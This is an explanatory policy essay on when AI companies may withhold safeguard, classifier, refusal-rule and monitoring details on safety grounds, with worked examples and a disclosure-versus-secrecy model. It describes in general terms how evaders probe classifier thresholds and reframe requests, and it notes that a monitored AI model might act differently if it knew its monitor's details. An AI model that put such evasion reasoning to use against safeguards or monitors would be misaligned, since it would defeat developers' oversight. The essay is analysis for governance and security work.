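# Safety as a reason for withholding information about deployed AI systems

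## What is withheld about deployed AI systems, and the reasons given

A deployed AI system is one that people outside the company that built it can use, such as a chatbot on the web or a model that other firms call from their own software. Most large developers publish a system card with each new model, which reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Some also publish a behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which sets out how they want the model to act. But these companies often withhold other information, such as a model's size, its training data, exactly which requests it will refuse, and which conversations their staff read.

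Organisations that run AI systems often say they must withhold information about them for safety or security reasons, because publishing it would help someone do harm. A protective rationale is a reason of this kind, one that appeals to preventing harm to users, third parties or the public. Governments also give such reasons. The opposing case is for transparency, which here means making information about a system available to people outside the organisation that runs it.

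Both sides can cite evidence. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It called for more information on how developers acquire data, secure their models and test them before release, and on what happens once people use them. Since then, companies have scored lower on outside assessments of how much they disclose.

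### The path of one request

Suppose a toxicologist asks Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in 2026, to suggest changes to a drug molecule.

When a user sends a message to the model, the software puts a system prompt before it, which contains standing instructions written in advance by Anthropic or the business that built the app. The prompt might set the tone, name the tools the model can call, or list subjects to avoid. The software may also add notes from earlier conversations and any files the user attached. A company could publish its system prompt word for word, summarise it, or say only that one exists.

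For the model itself, a company could publish technical specifications, which report how it built the model, covering size, training data, computing power and design. It could also publish the behaviour specification, which describes how the company intends the model to behave. Someone who has only the behaviour specification cannot tell how far the model falls short of those aims.

A safeguard classifier is a separate program that runs alongside the model, scans requests or answers for prohibited content, and triggers a block or some other response when it finds any. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the company's classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a safeguarded biology task or when the model produces something harmful. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says these checks run on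 every request and cover everything the model takes in, including saved memory, web search results and files. So a journal article that the toxicologist attached could trigger a block even if her question alone would not.

The help page lists four areas where the classifiers act: offensive cybersecurity; much of the biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, including toxicology and drug design; distillation (training another model on this model's outputs); and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. Anthropic calls the blocks "intentionally broad" and advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research.

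The developer could publish more at this stage, starting with sample requests that fall on either side of the line. It could also publish error rates. As of September 2026, the help page lists biology among the categories with the fewest false alarms but gives no figures. It would reveal more by publishing the score at which the classifier blocks a request, the examples used to train it, or the classifier itself. Each of these disclosures would help the toxicologist contest a mistaken block, but would also help someone trying to get around the classifier.

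If the classifier flags her request, the system passes it to a less capable model, in this case Claude Opus 5, instead of simply refusing. This is called a fallback. She sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. A programmer using Fable 5 through its software interface can also see whether a classifier blocked a request or the model itself refused it. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that both produce the same general stop signal, but a further field gives the category of the classifier responsible for a block. The difference matters to anyone who wants to complain, since a badly designed classifier and an overcautious model need different fixes. It can also affect her bill, because Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifiers block, even when the block comes before any output.

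After the system answers, the company may keep a log of the exchange. Automated scans may look for patterns across many conversations, and an employee may read the ones they flag. The company may then close the account, or in rare cases report the user to the police. Without identifying anyone, it could publish how long it keeps logs, what leads an employee to read them, how many accounts it closes, how many reports it makes to the police and how a user can appeal.

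Information about a deployed system can be sorted into four kinds: technical specifications, behaviour specifications, refusal criteria and monitoring practices. Refusal criteria are the rules and thresholds that decide which requests a system declines, limits or sends to another model. Monitoring practices are what a company logs, scans and has people read, and what it does afterwards. Some items belong to more than one kind. Anthropic writes in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that it is refining its safeguards partly by "factoring in a range of account trust signals". Such signals come from monitoring and then help decide what the system refuses. The kinds are still worth separating because disclosing them carries different risks. Someone trying to get past a filter might learn a lot from its threshold but almost nothing from the amount of computing power behind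 the model.

### Holding back a model and holding back facts about it

Companies also withhold whole models for safety, which is easily confused with withholding information about them. At the end of September 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, and gave it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts so that hackers could not misuse it. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, an AFP story in Hürriyet Daily News, quoted Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, on the need for "a phased approach". Google gave the US government early access and promised to gather testers' feedback before a wider release. About two weeks later, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model's release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

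Google restricted access to Argon, but throughout the fortnight the public knew that the model existed, roughly what it could do, and why they could not use it. In October Google also published a long account of its testing, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), with sections on the safeguards that operate while the model answers, on monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and on resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to drop its restrictions).

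In July 2026 Google reserved Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and patching software flaws, for governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* pointed out that Google did not publish its criteria for choosing them. A hospital that wanted to check its own systems with the model could not tell what it would have to show to get access. There may be a good reason to keep such criteria private, since an impostor could use them to fake its credentials, but that reason differs from the one for restricting the model and needs its own evidence. Similarly, anyone could use Argon after 13 October, so the danger of giving people access could no longer explain withholding any information about how it worked.

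### Known and unknown secrets

It also matters whether outsiders know that something is being withheld. The legal scholar David Pozen built a theory of government secrecy on this difference in *Deep Secrecy* (2010). He calls a secret shallow when members of the public know that officials are denying them a particular item of information, and deep when a small group of officials conceals even the fact that it is concealing something. Photographs of detainee abuse, for example, are a shallow secret if people know that an agency holds them but not what they show, and a deep secret if nobody outside suspects that the agency has any such evidence.

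Pozen took the terms from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who had applied them to private dealings such as contracts, and he turned her two categories into a continuum. A secret's depth depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. The sorts of people matter because they have different duties. In his example of a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign leader, telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers might change the outcome, since their job is to enforce the law and they may try to stop the plot. Likewise, an AI company's safeguard becomes a shallower secret if the company's lawyers and an outside auditor know about it as well as the engineers who built it.

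The account trust signals for Opus 5 are a shallow secret because the help page discloses that they exist but not what they are. A user can therefore ask about them, complain, or take her business elsewhere. If Anthropic had used such signals without mentioning them, she would not have known to ask. Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) makes the same point about freedom-of-information law, where people have trouble requesting records that they do not know exist. Other cases fall between shallow and deep secrecy. For example, Willison (2026) found that the Fable 5 system card disclosed a safeguard that users would not see when it acted on their own requests.

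Knowing that chatbots have safeguards gives a user no notice that her own answers might be weaker than they should be. A company might still argue that nothing about the safeguards is a deep secret, because everyone knows they exist. Pozen anticipates this argument and argues that hardly any secret is deep if it is described generally enough. For example, everyone may know that a president wants to defeat terrorists without having any inkling of a particular method.

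Pozen's argument about governments only partly applies to companies, because some of it rests on citizens being the source of a government's authority, and users are not the source of an AI company's authority. Scheppele's original argument fits better. She held that deep secrets between contracting parties are presumptively unjust, because the person in the dark cannot protect herself however careful she is, and a chatbot user has a contract with the company. The presumption is not absolute. Pozen mentions the surprise party, which the host must hide completely for the guest's own benefit, and a trap for attackers may work only while they do not suspect it. Still, the main practical lesson applies to companies too. A secret can be made shallower by disclosing that it exists without disclosing its contents, so a company that has good reason to hide a threshold can usually admit to having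 one.

### Readers and accountability

A company that withholds information from the public can still share it with selected people. Users want to know why the system blocked them and who can read what they typed. Researchers need enough detail to repeat a test and some assurance that the company will not punish them for running it, which is why Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for outside evaluators. An auditor can examine internal records under a duty of confidence, and a regulator may be able to demand those records and impose a penalty. The wider public, including journalists, needs less detail, but enough to judge whether the rules for AI companies are any good. A threshold that would help attackers if published may do no harm if only an auditor sees it, though each additional reader could leak it.

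Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences can be informal, such as ruinous publicity, and they can come from someone other than the forum, as when an ombudsman exposes a failing and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates accountability from merely providing information, so a company does not become accountable just by disclosing information.

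He therefore treats transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since publishing information does not guarantee that any particular body will scrutinise it. Anthropic's help pages, for example, explain the blocks and invite users to send feedback about mistaken ones, but they name no outside body that could judge a complaint and require a change. Conversely, a regulator that inspects a classifier in private, questions its designers and can fine the company holds the company to account, even though the public learns very little.

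Bovens wrote about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition is not limited to public bodies. He also allows an actor to take on the obligation voluntarily, for example by submitting to an audit that no law requires. This matters for AI because most risk management was still voluntary at the start of 2026, though Bengio and colleagues noted that a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into legal requirements. A voluntary system card could be part of an accountability relationship, provided that somebody can question the developer about it and bad answers can have consequences.

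### The reasons for silence

There are several safety reasons for withholding information, and they protect different people. The most serious is that the information itself would help someone make a weapon or attack a computer system, as a detailed record of a model's correct answers in a bioweapons test might. Another is that the information would show people how to get past a rule, even if it taught them nothing about weapons. For instance, they might learn to keep a request's score just below the level at which a classifier blocks it.

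A company may also say that disclosure would hurt the user, since someone in a crisis who knows which phrases bring up a helpline may avoid typing them. The company may also cite the privacy of other people, who often appear in conversation logs and police reports. National security is usually the government's reason, for example when officials do not want a company to reveal what a test showed about a model's ability to break into foreign networks.

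Companies also withhold information for commercial and legal reasons. A company may fear that competitors will copy its design, owe confidentiality to the firms that sold it data, want to preserve a trade secret, or worry that a statement about its training data will be used in a copyright suit. It can also have several reasons for withholding the same information. Blocking distillation, for example, keeps dangerous abilities away from people who might remove the safeguards, and it also keeps rivals from copying the model at low cost. Keeping a trade secret is legitimate, but the risk of lost sales justifies much less secrecy than the risk of a bioweapon does.

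### The argument in five premises

Put generally, the case for withholding an item of information on protective grounds runs as follows.

1. Publishing this item would enable serious harm.
2. Those who would do the harm cannot readily get the information otherwise.
3. The harm prevented exceeds the protection lost when outsiders cannot find faults.
4. The loss of accountability is smaller than the gain in security, or another check makes it good.
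5. No narrower withholding would do.

Premise 1 looks plausible for the exact score at which a biology classifier blocks a request, since an attacker who knew the score could reword a request until it fell just below. Premise 2 is weaker because anyone with an account can submit variations and see which ones get through. Anthropic seems aware of this. It says it charges for some blocked requests "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards", and a charge makes trial and error more expensive, though a determined attacker may be willing to pay.

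In premise 3, security is a reason both for and against withholding the threshold. If outsiders could study it, one of them might notice that a whole class of dangerous requests scores too low, and the company could fix the fault before an attacker found it. Under premise 4, the loss is that the toxicologist cannot show that the threshold is in the wrong place if she does not know where it is. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted organisations access to its most capable models, might solve her practical problem, but it would not let anyone outside the company judge the threshold. As for premise 5, the company could keep the score private and still publish the rate at which the classifier blocks harmless questions.

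The argument needs some adjustment for the other rationales. When information is withheld to protect privacy, publishing it is itself the harm, even if no attacker uses it, and premise 2 becomes the question of whether the information is already public. When it is withheld for the user's own welfare, the user may be the one who acts on it, and her wish to know deserves some weight, unlike an attacker's.

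All five premises have to hold for the particular item and for the particular readers it would be withheld from. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33 per cent sure that all five are true. This figure is only an illustration, because the premises are not independent. If attackers already have the information, for example, withholding it prevents little harm, so premise 3 is doubtful too. A company might argue that a one-in-three chance is enough when the harm is a pandemic. That argument has some force, but premises 3 and 4 already take the size of the harm into account, and it should not be counted again to excuse leaving the other premises unexamined.

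## Does publishing safeguards help attackers more than defenders?

Premises 1 to 3 concern what attackers and defenders do with information, which cipher designers have argued about since the nineteenth century. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published an essay on military cryptography with six requirements for a cipher. One was that the system should not require secrecy and that it "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", as *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* translates it. In the modern version, given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), security must depend only on the choice of key, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge.

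An army that loses a key can issue another the same day, but an army whose cipher design leaks has to invent a new cipher and retrain everyone who uses it. Petitcolas argues more generally that any secret is a place where a system can break, so a designer should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace.

The principle rules out security through obscurity, which means relying on the secrecy of a defence's design to keep the defence effective. It does not require anyone to publish. A general could follow it and still keep a cipher manual secret, provided the cipher would hold if a spy copied the manual. But the principle is awkward for a company that defends premise 1 for the design of a classifier. If publishing the design would let many attackers through, the classifier is weak by Kerckhoffs's standard, and the company is relying on nobody finding out how it works.

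That may be too harsh, because so far nobody seems to know how to build a classifier that meets the standard. Someone who knows everything about a good cipher except the key still faces more possible keys than any computer can try. A classifier makes statistical judgements about what requests mean, and some of them will be wrong however well the company guards it. The law professor Peter Swire, formerly the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, described his work as asking how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalises. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), he wrote that he had tried to show a series of settings where it probably does not.

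### Which parts of a safeguard resemble a key

A good key is short and easy to replace, and an attacker cannot find it by trying every possibility. Keeping it secret does not harm honest people, because they can judge the lock without it.

Some parts of an AI safeguard are keys in the ordinary sense, such as the credentials that let an employee switch off a classifier or give a vetted laboratory access to a less restricted model. The private questions a company uses to test its classifier are fairly similar to keys. Like exam questions, they lose their value once people have seen them, but the company can write more.

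The score at which a classifier blocks a request works poorly as a secret key, even though it is a single number that an engineer can change in a minute. It takes few trials to learn roughly where the score lies, and the company cannot change it freely because every change also alters which harmless requests get through. A toxicologist with harmless questions therefore has a stake in that score, whereas she has none in other people's passwords.

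The trained classifier is even less like a key. It is large, replacing it takes time and money, and it contains most of what an outsider would want to inspect. Yet it is probably the item a company has most reason to hide. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire suggested that defenders could change their defences often and at random, so that whatever attackers learned from one attempt would be out of date by the next. A company that regularly retrained its classifier, or ran several versions at once, would make its secret easier to replace and so more like a key. It would also have a weaker case for keeping old versions private, though an old version might still resemble the current one too closely to publish.

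The list of subjects that a classifier covers is plainly part of the design, and Anthropic already publishes one for Fable 5.

### When hiding a defence works

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, reconciles two conflicting slogans: "there is no security through obscurity," from computer-security experts, and "loose lips sink ships," from the Second World War. He sorts disclosures into four cases based on how much they help attackers find weaknesses they would otherwise have missed, and how much they help defenders by teaching them how to fix the weaknesses or alerting more of them to the problem.

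| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

A behaviour specification probably belongs in the open-source cell, since critics can improve it and attackers learn little from it. A working classifier might belong in either of the bottom cells, because publishing it would help attackers and might or might not help defenders, depending on who else studied it and what they did with their findings.

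Much of Swire's argument is about how hidden defences become less effective as attackers learn about them. His example in the 2001 draft is a pit covered with leaves. It works well against the first trespasser, but if he survives he will walk round it next time, and he may tell his friends. Three things decide how long the trick lasts: how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they share what they learn. Attacking a walled city was expensive and dangerous, whereas a hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times from home. Swire reported that the US military's computers came under attack more than 10,000 times a month. A hidden trap may work the first ten times, but it is unlikely to keep working against attacks this frequent.

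A public chatbot looks much more like the firewall than the city, and people can share what they find within minutes. That weakens premise 2 for anything users can learn by trial and error, not only for a threshold. Closing accounts and charging for blocked requests may slow the learning.

Secrets may still last longer than this suggests. After interviewing network-security experts, Swire came to think that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were "script kiddies", who followed someone else's instructions and gave up if a step failed. His model can't be used to calculate how slowly, because its variables are ranked high or low rather than given numbers, as the security writer Adam Shostack pointed out in *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004). Replying on Shostack's blog, Swire agreed that it was often hard to estimate how much attackers learn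 from an attack.

Swire made a firm exception for surveillance. A trespasser who comes across a hidden pit learns where it is, but he can walk past a hidden camera many times and learn nothing. A classifier that blocks a request and tells the user so is like the pit. An automated scan of stored conversations is closer to the camera, because the person it catches may find out only when the company closes the account, and even then may not know which message was responsible. On security grounds alone, the case for hiding what triggers an account review is stronger than the case for hiding what triggers a block. Anthropic has argued that a safeguard's visibility is a weakness, since people can probe what they can see. Swire did not think security settled the matter even for surveillance, because openness also lets outsiders check whether the people doing the watching obey the law.

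For defenders, hosted AI models differ from the software Swire had in mind. He found that disclosure helps most when many third parties use a product, nobody can inform only the friendly ones, and no hierarchy can make them install a repair. A company that runs its model on its own servers can repair the classifier once for everybody, without its customers needing to know what was wrong. In this respect it is more like an army than the maintainers of a free operating system, so publication mostly loses one of its usual benefits.

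Publishing safeguards still has some benefit for defenders, because rival developers can learn from it. Bommasani and colleagues note that researchers have reused jailbreaks written for one language model against many others, so a weakness in one company's safeguards may well exist in a competitor's. The competitor needs to know about it, but the two companies could share the details privately.

There is also reason to be wary of a company's judgement about what to withhold. Swire argued in the draft that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more about their systems than is best for society, and that government agencies, which face no market pressure, have strong incentives to do the same.

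### What attackers gain from a publication

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He distinguishes several types. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough for a well-prepared person to cause harm. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a particularly potent possibility, even if the facts are already published.

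The attention hazard makes premise 2 harder to judge. An adversary has to work out which of many possible ways to do harm would be effective, and a document that gathers scattered public facts and marks the important ones can save him a lot of work. A developer's frank list of the subjects on which its classifier performs worst might do this even if it contained nothing new. But secrecy can draw attention too. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, an attacker who sees a company working hard to hide a particular thing may reasonably conclude that it is worth finding.

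Bostrom catalogues the harms of information and says he does not weigh them against its benefits. Showing that the details of a safeguard are an information hazard therefore supports premise 1 but does not affect the other premises.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) try to weigh how much publishing research helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model whose larger versions OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. Drawing on computer security, critics argued that attackers would build their own model anyway, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy does not provide security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published the result, partly to show that holding it back was futile.

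The first of those arguments is about what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, meaning that the attacker would have got the knowledge without the publication. This restates premise 2, and their treatment makes the premise easier to defend. Showing that the most capable attackers already know something is not enough, since many others have less skill and money. The people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the information but not to discover it. An expert in breaking AI safeguards might learn little from a published threshold, and a complete beginner might not know what to do with it. Any damage comes from those in between, and nobody outside the companies has a good idea of how many there are.

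They also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every laboratory reasoned that way, they would all publish. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. The same objection applies equally to secrecy, as when a company withholds an error rate because its rivals do.

### Why a published flaw in AI may be harder to patch

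Publishing a flaw in ordinary software often helps security because a fix can follow quickly. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully removes the flaw, and users' machines often install it automatically. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels and office buildings use. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and by his own account no simple and completely effective remedy existed short of giving up master keys. Any change to the locks also had to be made by hand in thousands of buildings.

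Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the locks, because it exploits social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and very hard to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

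This conclusion does not carry over directly to safeguards. They studied research that people might turn against the rest of society, where defence can require changing social habits, whereas a company can change a classifier on its own server. They note that a repair to a website takes effect immediately. The same is true of a hosted model, though not of a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer cannot recall the copies. Getting a repair to users of a hosted model should therefore be at least as easy as it is for ordinary software.

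Repairs to AI safeguards seem to be distributed very quickly, but they may be only partial. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness could be removed by a fairly superficial change or lies in the fundamentals of the system. Correcting a faulty line of code usually removes the flaw, but a company that retrains a classifier to catch one family of dangerous requests may miss a similar family, and the classifier may start blocking more of a toxicologist's ordinary questions.

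A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, and a system for detecting them. Articles that had already passed the detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the team trained the detector on many of the new articles. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason not to make a detection system freely available. This is one result about detecting machine-written text, and a classifier that screens requests might behave differently. But access to the detector gave attackers an advantage that retraining largely removed, so how much publishing helps them depends a good deal on how soon defenders retrain.

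### Whether publicity speeds up repairs

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) compared how quickly vendors released patches before and after the public learned of a flaw. They combined records from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, with records from the security website SecurityFocus. Disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if an undisclosed flaw had the same small chance of being patched each week and waited 20 weeks on average, multiplying that chance by two and a half would cut the average wait to eight weeks.

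An earlier paper, *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004), also looked at attackers. It found that vendors responded quickly to instant disclosure, but that disclosure also increased the frequency of attacks, which then declined over time. The study therefore provides evidence for premise 1 and against premise 3, and the net effect on security depends on whether the quick vendor response outweighs the additional attacks.

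Using data the team had released, the blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched. The simple curve went against the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. Such a curve can mislead, because the people who find a flaw choose how to report it. If they tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors rush to fix those anyway, private reporting will seem to speed up patching more than it does. Measuring the effect of publicity therefore requires comparing flaws of similar severity.

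These figures also come from a period when attackers and defenders worked more slowly. In July 2026 the security-training firm PentesterLab (2026) wrote that AI had made it much easier to turn small pieces of public information into working attacks, though it also thought AI helped defenders write and deploy patches faster. If both sides have sped up, the old ratio may or may not still hold.

These studies also differ from the case of safeguards because Arora and colleagues measured what happened after somebody had found a flaw and announced it. When a company publishes the design of a classifier, outsiders would still have to study it, find a weakness and report it rather than use it. The studies are good evidence that public pressure gets vendors to act, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone would study a published design.

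### Designs and particular setups

Two recent publications on AI policy seem to disagree. Bommasani and colleagues write in their 2025 report for California that computer security "strongly suggests" that security through obscurity will not work for AI. They think developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, especially risks that other models have already shown. For a specific vulnerability, they want coordinated disclosure, in which the finder warns those who can fix the flaw before making it public.

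Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, which covers models that developers use inside their own companies, for example to do AI research. They think that describing alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, will generally not reveal specific vulnerabilities, but that disclosing a specific monitoring setup or classifier could expose weaknesses in safeguards, which catch particular violations by hostile users or misbehaving models. For safeguards, they recommend publishing a high-level or redacted account and giving the details to trusted third parties and regulators.

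The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both would publish the general approach and handle a known flaw with care, but they differ over publishing the details of a working safeguard in which nobody has yet found a flaw. Neither side measures whether publication helps attackers more than defenders. Bommasani and colleagues rely on an analogy with computer security that Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to take for granted, and Charnock and colleagues say only that disclosure could expose weaknesses.

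Under Swire's model, both could be right about their own cases. Outsiders have few chances to test a monitor inside a company, so details of how it works may stay secret for longer. The monitored AI model is itself an unusual adversary, because it might behave differently if it had those details. Many people probe a public chatbot's classifier every day, so hiding its general design is likely to delay attackers for less time.

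Charnock and colleagues also supply some evidence about premise 3. David Rein, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers, and used the weaknesses the testers found to strengthen their safeguards. In these cases outsiders found things that insiders had missed, which is a strong reason not to keep a safeguard's details from everyone outside the company. But the companies got this help by giving a few people private access, not by publishing the details. The case for going further is that many more people could help. Bommasani and colleagues argue that thousands of people are willing to evaluate AI risks, far more than any company could hire,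 and that they bring a wider range of backgrounds than a developer's own staff.

### The speed of the repair

An invented example shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose a company's classifier has a weakness that the company has not noticed. Attackers try to get past the classifier 100 times a week, and each success does the same amount of harm.

If the company publishes the details, 1.5 per cent of attempts succeed for the first eight weeks. The company then uses outsiders' findings to repair the weakness, and 0.5 per cent succeed for the rest of the year. If it withholds the details, only 1 per cent succeed for the first eight weeks. By then attackers have learned the details by trial and error, so 1.5 per cent succeed for the next 12 weeks, until the company finds the weakness itself and repairs it. The last row of the table covers the case where the company publishes but no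 outsider helps, so the repair still comes at week 20.

| Policy | Weeks 1–8 | Weeks 9–20 | Weeks 21–52 | Successes in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish, repair after week 8 | 12 | 6 | 16 | 34 |
| Withhold, repair after week 20 | 8 | 18 | 16 | 42 |
| Publish, repair after week 20 | 12 | 18 | 16 | 46 |

Publishing leads to eight fewer successful attacks than secrecy in one version of the example and four more in the other, and the versions differ only in the date of the repair. Publishing adds four successful attacks at the start, because attackers skip eight weeks of learning and gain half a success in each of those weeks. Each week by which publishing brings the repair forward then prevents one successful attack. The two policies break even when publishing moves the repair from week 20 to week 16. The example's move from week 20 to week 8 happens to match the ratio that Arora and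 colleagues found for software, but a much smaller change would be enough for publishing to come out ahead.

Publishing the details can lead to fewer successful attacks than withholding them, even if attackers would never have learned them on their own. If attackers needed only two weeks to learn the details by trial, withholding would prevent just one successful attack, and publication would be justified if it brought the repair forward by more than a week. If they never learned the details, there would be 36 successful attacks under withholding, and publication would still result in fewer if it led to a repair before week 10.

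Other assumptions matter more. Suppose the repair were only partial and cut the success rate from 1.5 to 1.3 per cent. Publishing would then give about 69 successes and withholding about 68, even if publishing brought the repair 12 weeks earlier, because each week gained would prevent so few successes. Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts about patching AI would matter here. The number of attempts might also change. If publication drew enough attention that attackers made about 24 per cent more attempts all year, its advantage would disappear.

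The result also depends on how long the safeguard stays in use. Publishing allows more successful attacks in total than withholding until week 12, when both policies have allowed 14, and fewer after that. A company that replaced its classifier every two months would never reach that point, unless the new classifier had the same weaknesses as the old one, in which case the repair would carry over too.

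A company could also show the details only to a small group of outside testers. If the testers leaked nothing and their work led to a repair by week 8, the year's total would be 30, lower than with either publishing or keeping the details in-house. A repair at week 12 would give the same total as full publication, but a small group might take longer than that to find what a crowd would have found in eight weeks.

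## Should the rules for refusing requests be public?

A company's security case for secrecy is strongest for a working classifier. But the classifier only enforces what people at the company already decided the model should refuse, and the company can publish that decision without publishing the classifier.

### Four levels of detail

Suppose a chemistry student writing an essay on illegal drug laboratories asks a chatbot how people make methamphetamine and why temperature matters. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers a nearly identical request. A company could publish its criteria for refusing such requests at four levels of detail.

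The first level is the principle, or general aim, which here is that the model should not give detailed, actionable steps for illicit or dangerous activities. The second is the written rule, which applies the principle to a class of requests. OpenAI's rule forbids the model from giving a methamphetamine recipe with precise quantities, temperatures or durations, but lets it give a general overview and explain the dangers. The third level is the numerical threshold at which a classifier blocks a message, and the fourth is the classifier itself.

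| Level published | What the student learns | What an evader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Some chemistry questions are off limits | Nothing he had not guessed |
| Written rule | She can have an overview but not the reaction conditions, even for an essay | Which details the model should withhold, and which excuses should fail |
| Threshold | Very little, unless she can see her question's score | A target to stay below, if he can see scores |
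| Classifier | Which of her words caused a block, and how often coursework causes one | How thousands of rewordings score, tested on his own computer |

The written rule is most useful to the student, while the evader gains most from the classifier because he can test messages on it without paying for blocked requests or risking his account. Knowing the threshold, such as a cut-off of 0.7, is of little use to either of them if they cannot see what score a message gets, but it could help an evader who has obtained a copy of the classifier or a close imitation.

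Publishing the written rule carries some risk. OpenAI's 2025 rules let the model translate, summarise or correct restricted text that the user supplies, so an evader who reads them knows to present a request as a translation. OpenAI prepared for this by forbidding the model to fill in missing parts or refine dangerous details. It also reasoned that someone who already has the text gains little from a translation. The rule is therefore meant to work even when an evader has read it, roughly as Kerckhoffs required of a cipher.

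### When people can game a known rule

People game a rule when they change their behaviour to get a better result from it without serving its purpose. Fair Isaac, whose credit scores American lenders use, keeps its exact formula secret partly to stop borrowers from raising their scores without becoming more likely to repay. An AI company can similarly argue that if it publishes its rules for refusing requests, people will avoid what triggers a refusal and still get the dangerous answer.

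Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, analyse gaming as a series of moves and countermoves. An algorithm cannot directly measure the quality it is supposed to judge, so it relies on proxies, or measurable signs of that quality. People alter these signs, and the algorithm's owner then adjusts the algorithm. They note that some people do this to protest against the system rather than to get better treatment. Using examples that include credit scoring, hiring and criminal investigation, they find that the law encourages some of these moves and discourages others, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and autonomy. On their account, gaming is a real drawback of disclosure, but it does not always outweigh the benefits.

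Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that blanket claims about people gaming disclosed algorithms are overblown. They ask how closely a proxy used by the algorithm is tied to the factors that ought to decide the outcome, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it leads to wrong decisions. They conclude that people can game an algorithm in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure.

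The answers to these questions depend on which proxy a refusal rule uses. A user's stated purpose is a poor proxy because anyone can claim to teach chemistry. If a company publishes a rule that gives more detail to users who say they are teachers, evaders will say so too and some will get recipes. The company then has to verify the claim or drop the exception. OpenAI avoided this problem in its methamphetamine rule by allowing no exception for informational or historical questions.

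A rule about what the answer contains is much harder to game. If the model never gives quantities, temperatures or durations, someone who rewords his question to comply with the rule still does not get a recipe. The student might read the rule and ask for an overview instead, which is what OpenAI wants her to do. Because this change leads to a correct decision, it is not harmful gaming by the last of Cofone and Strandburg's tests.

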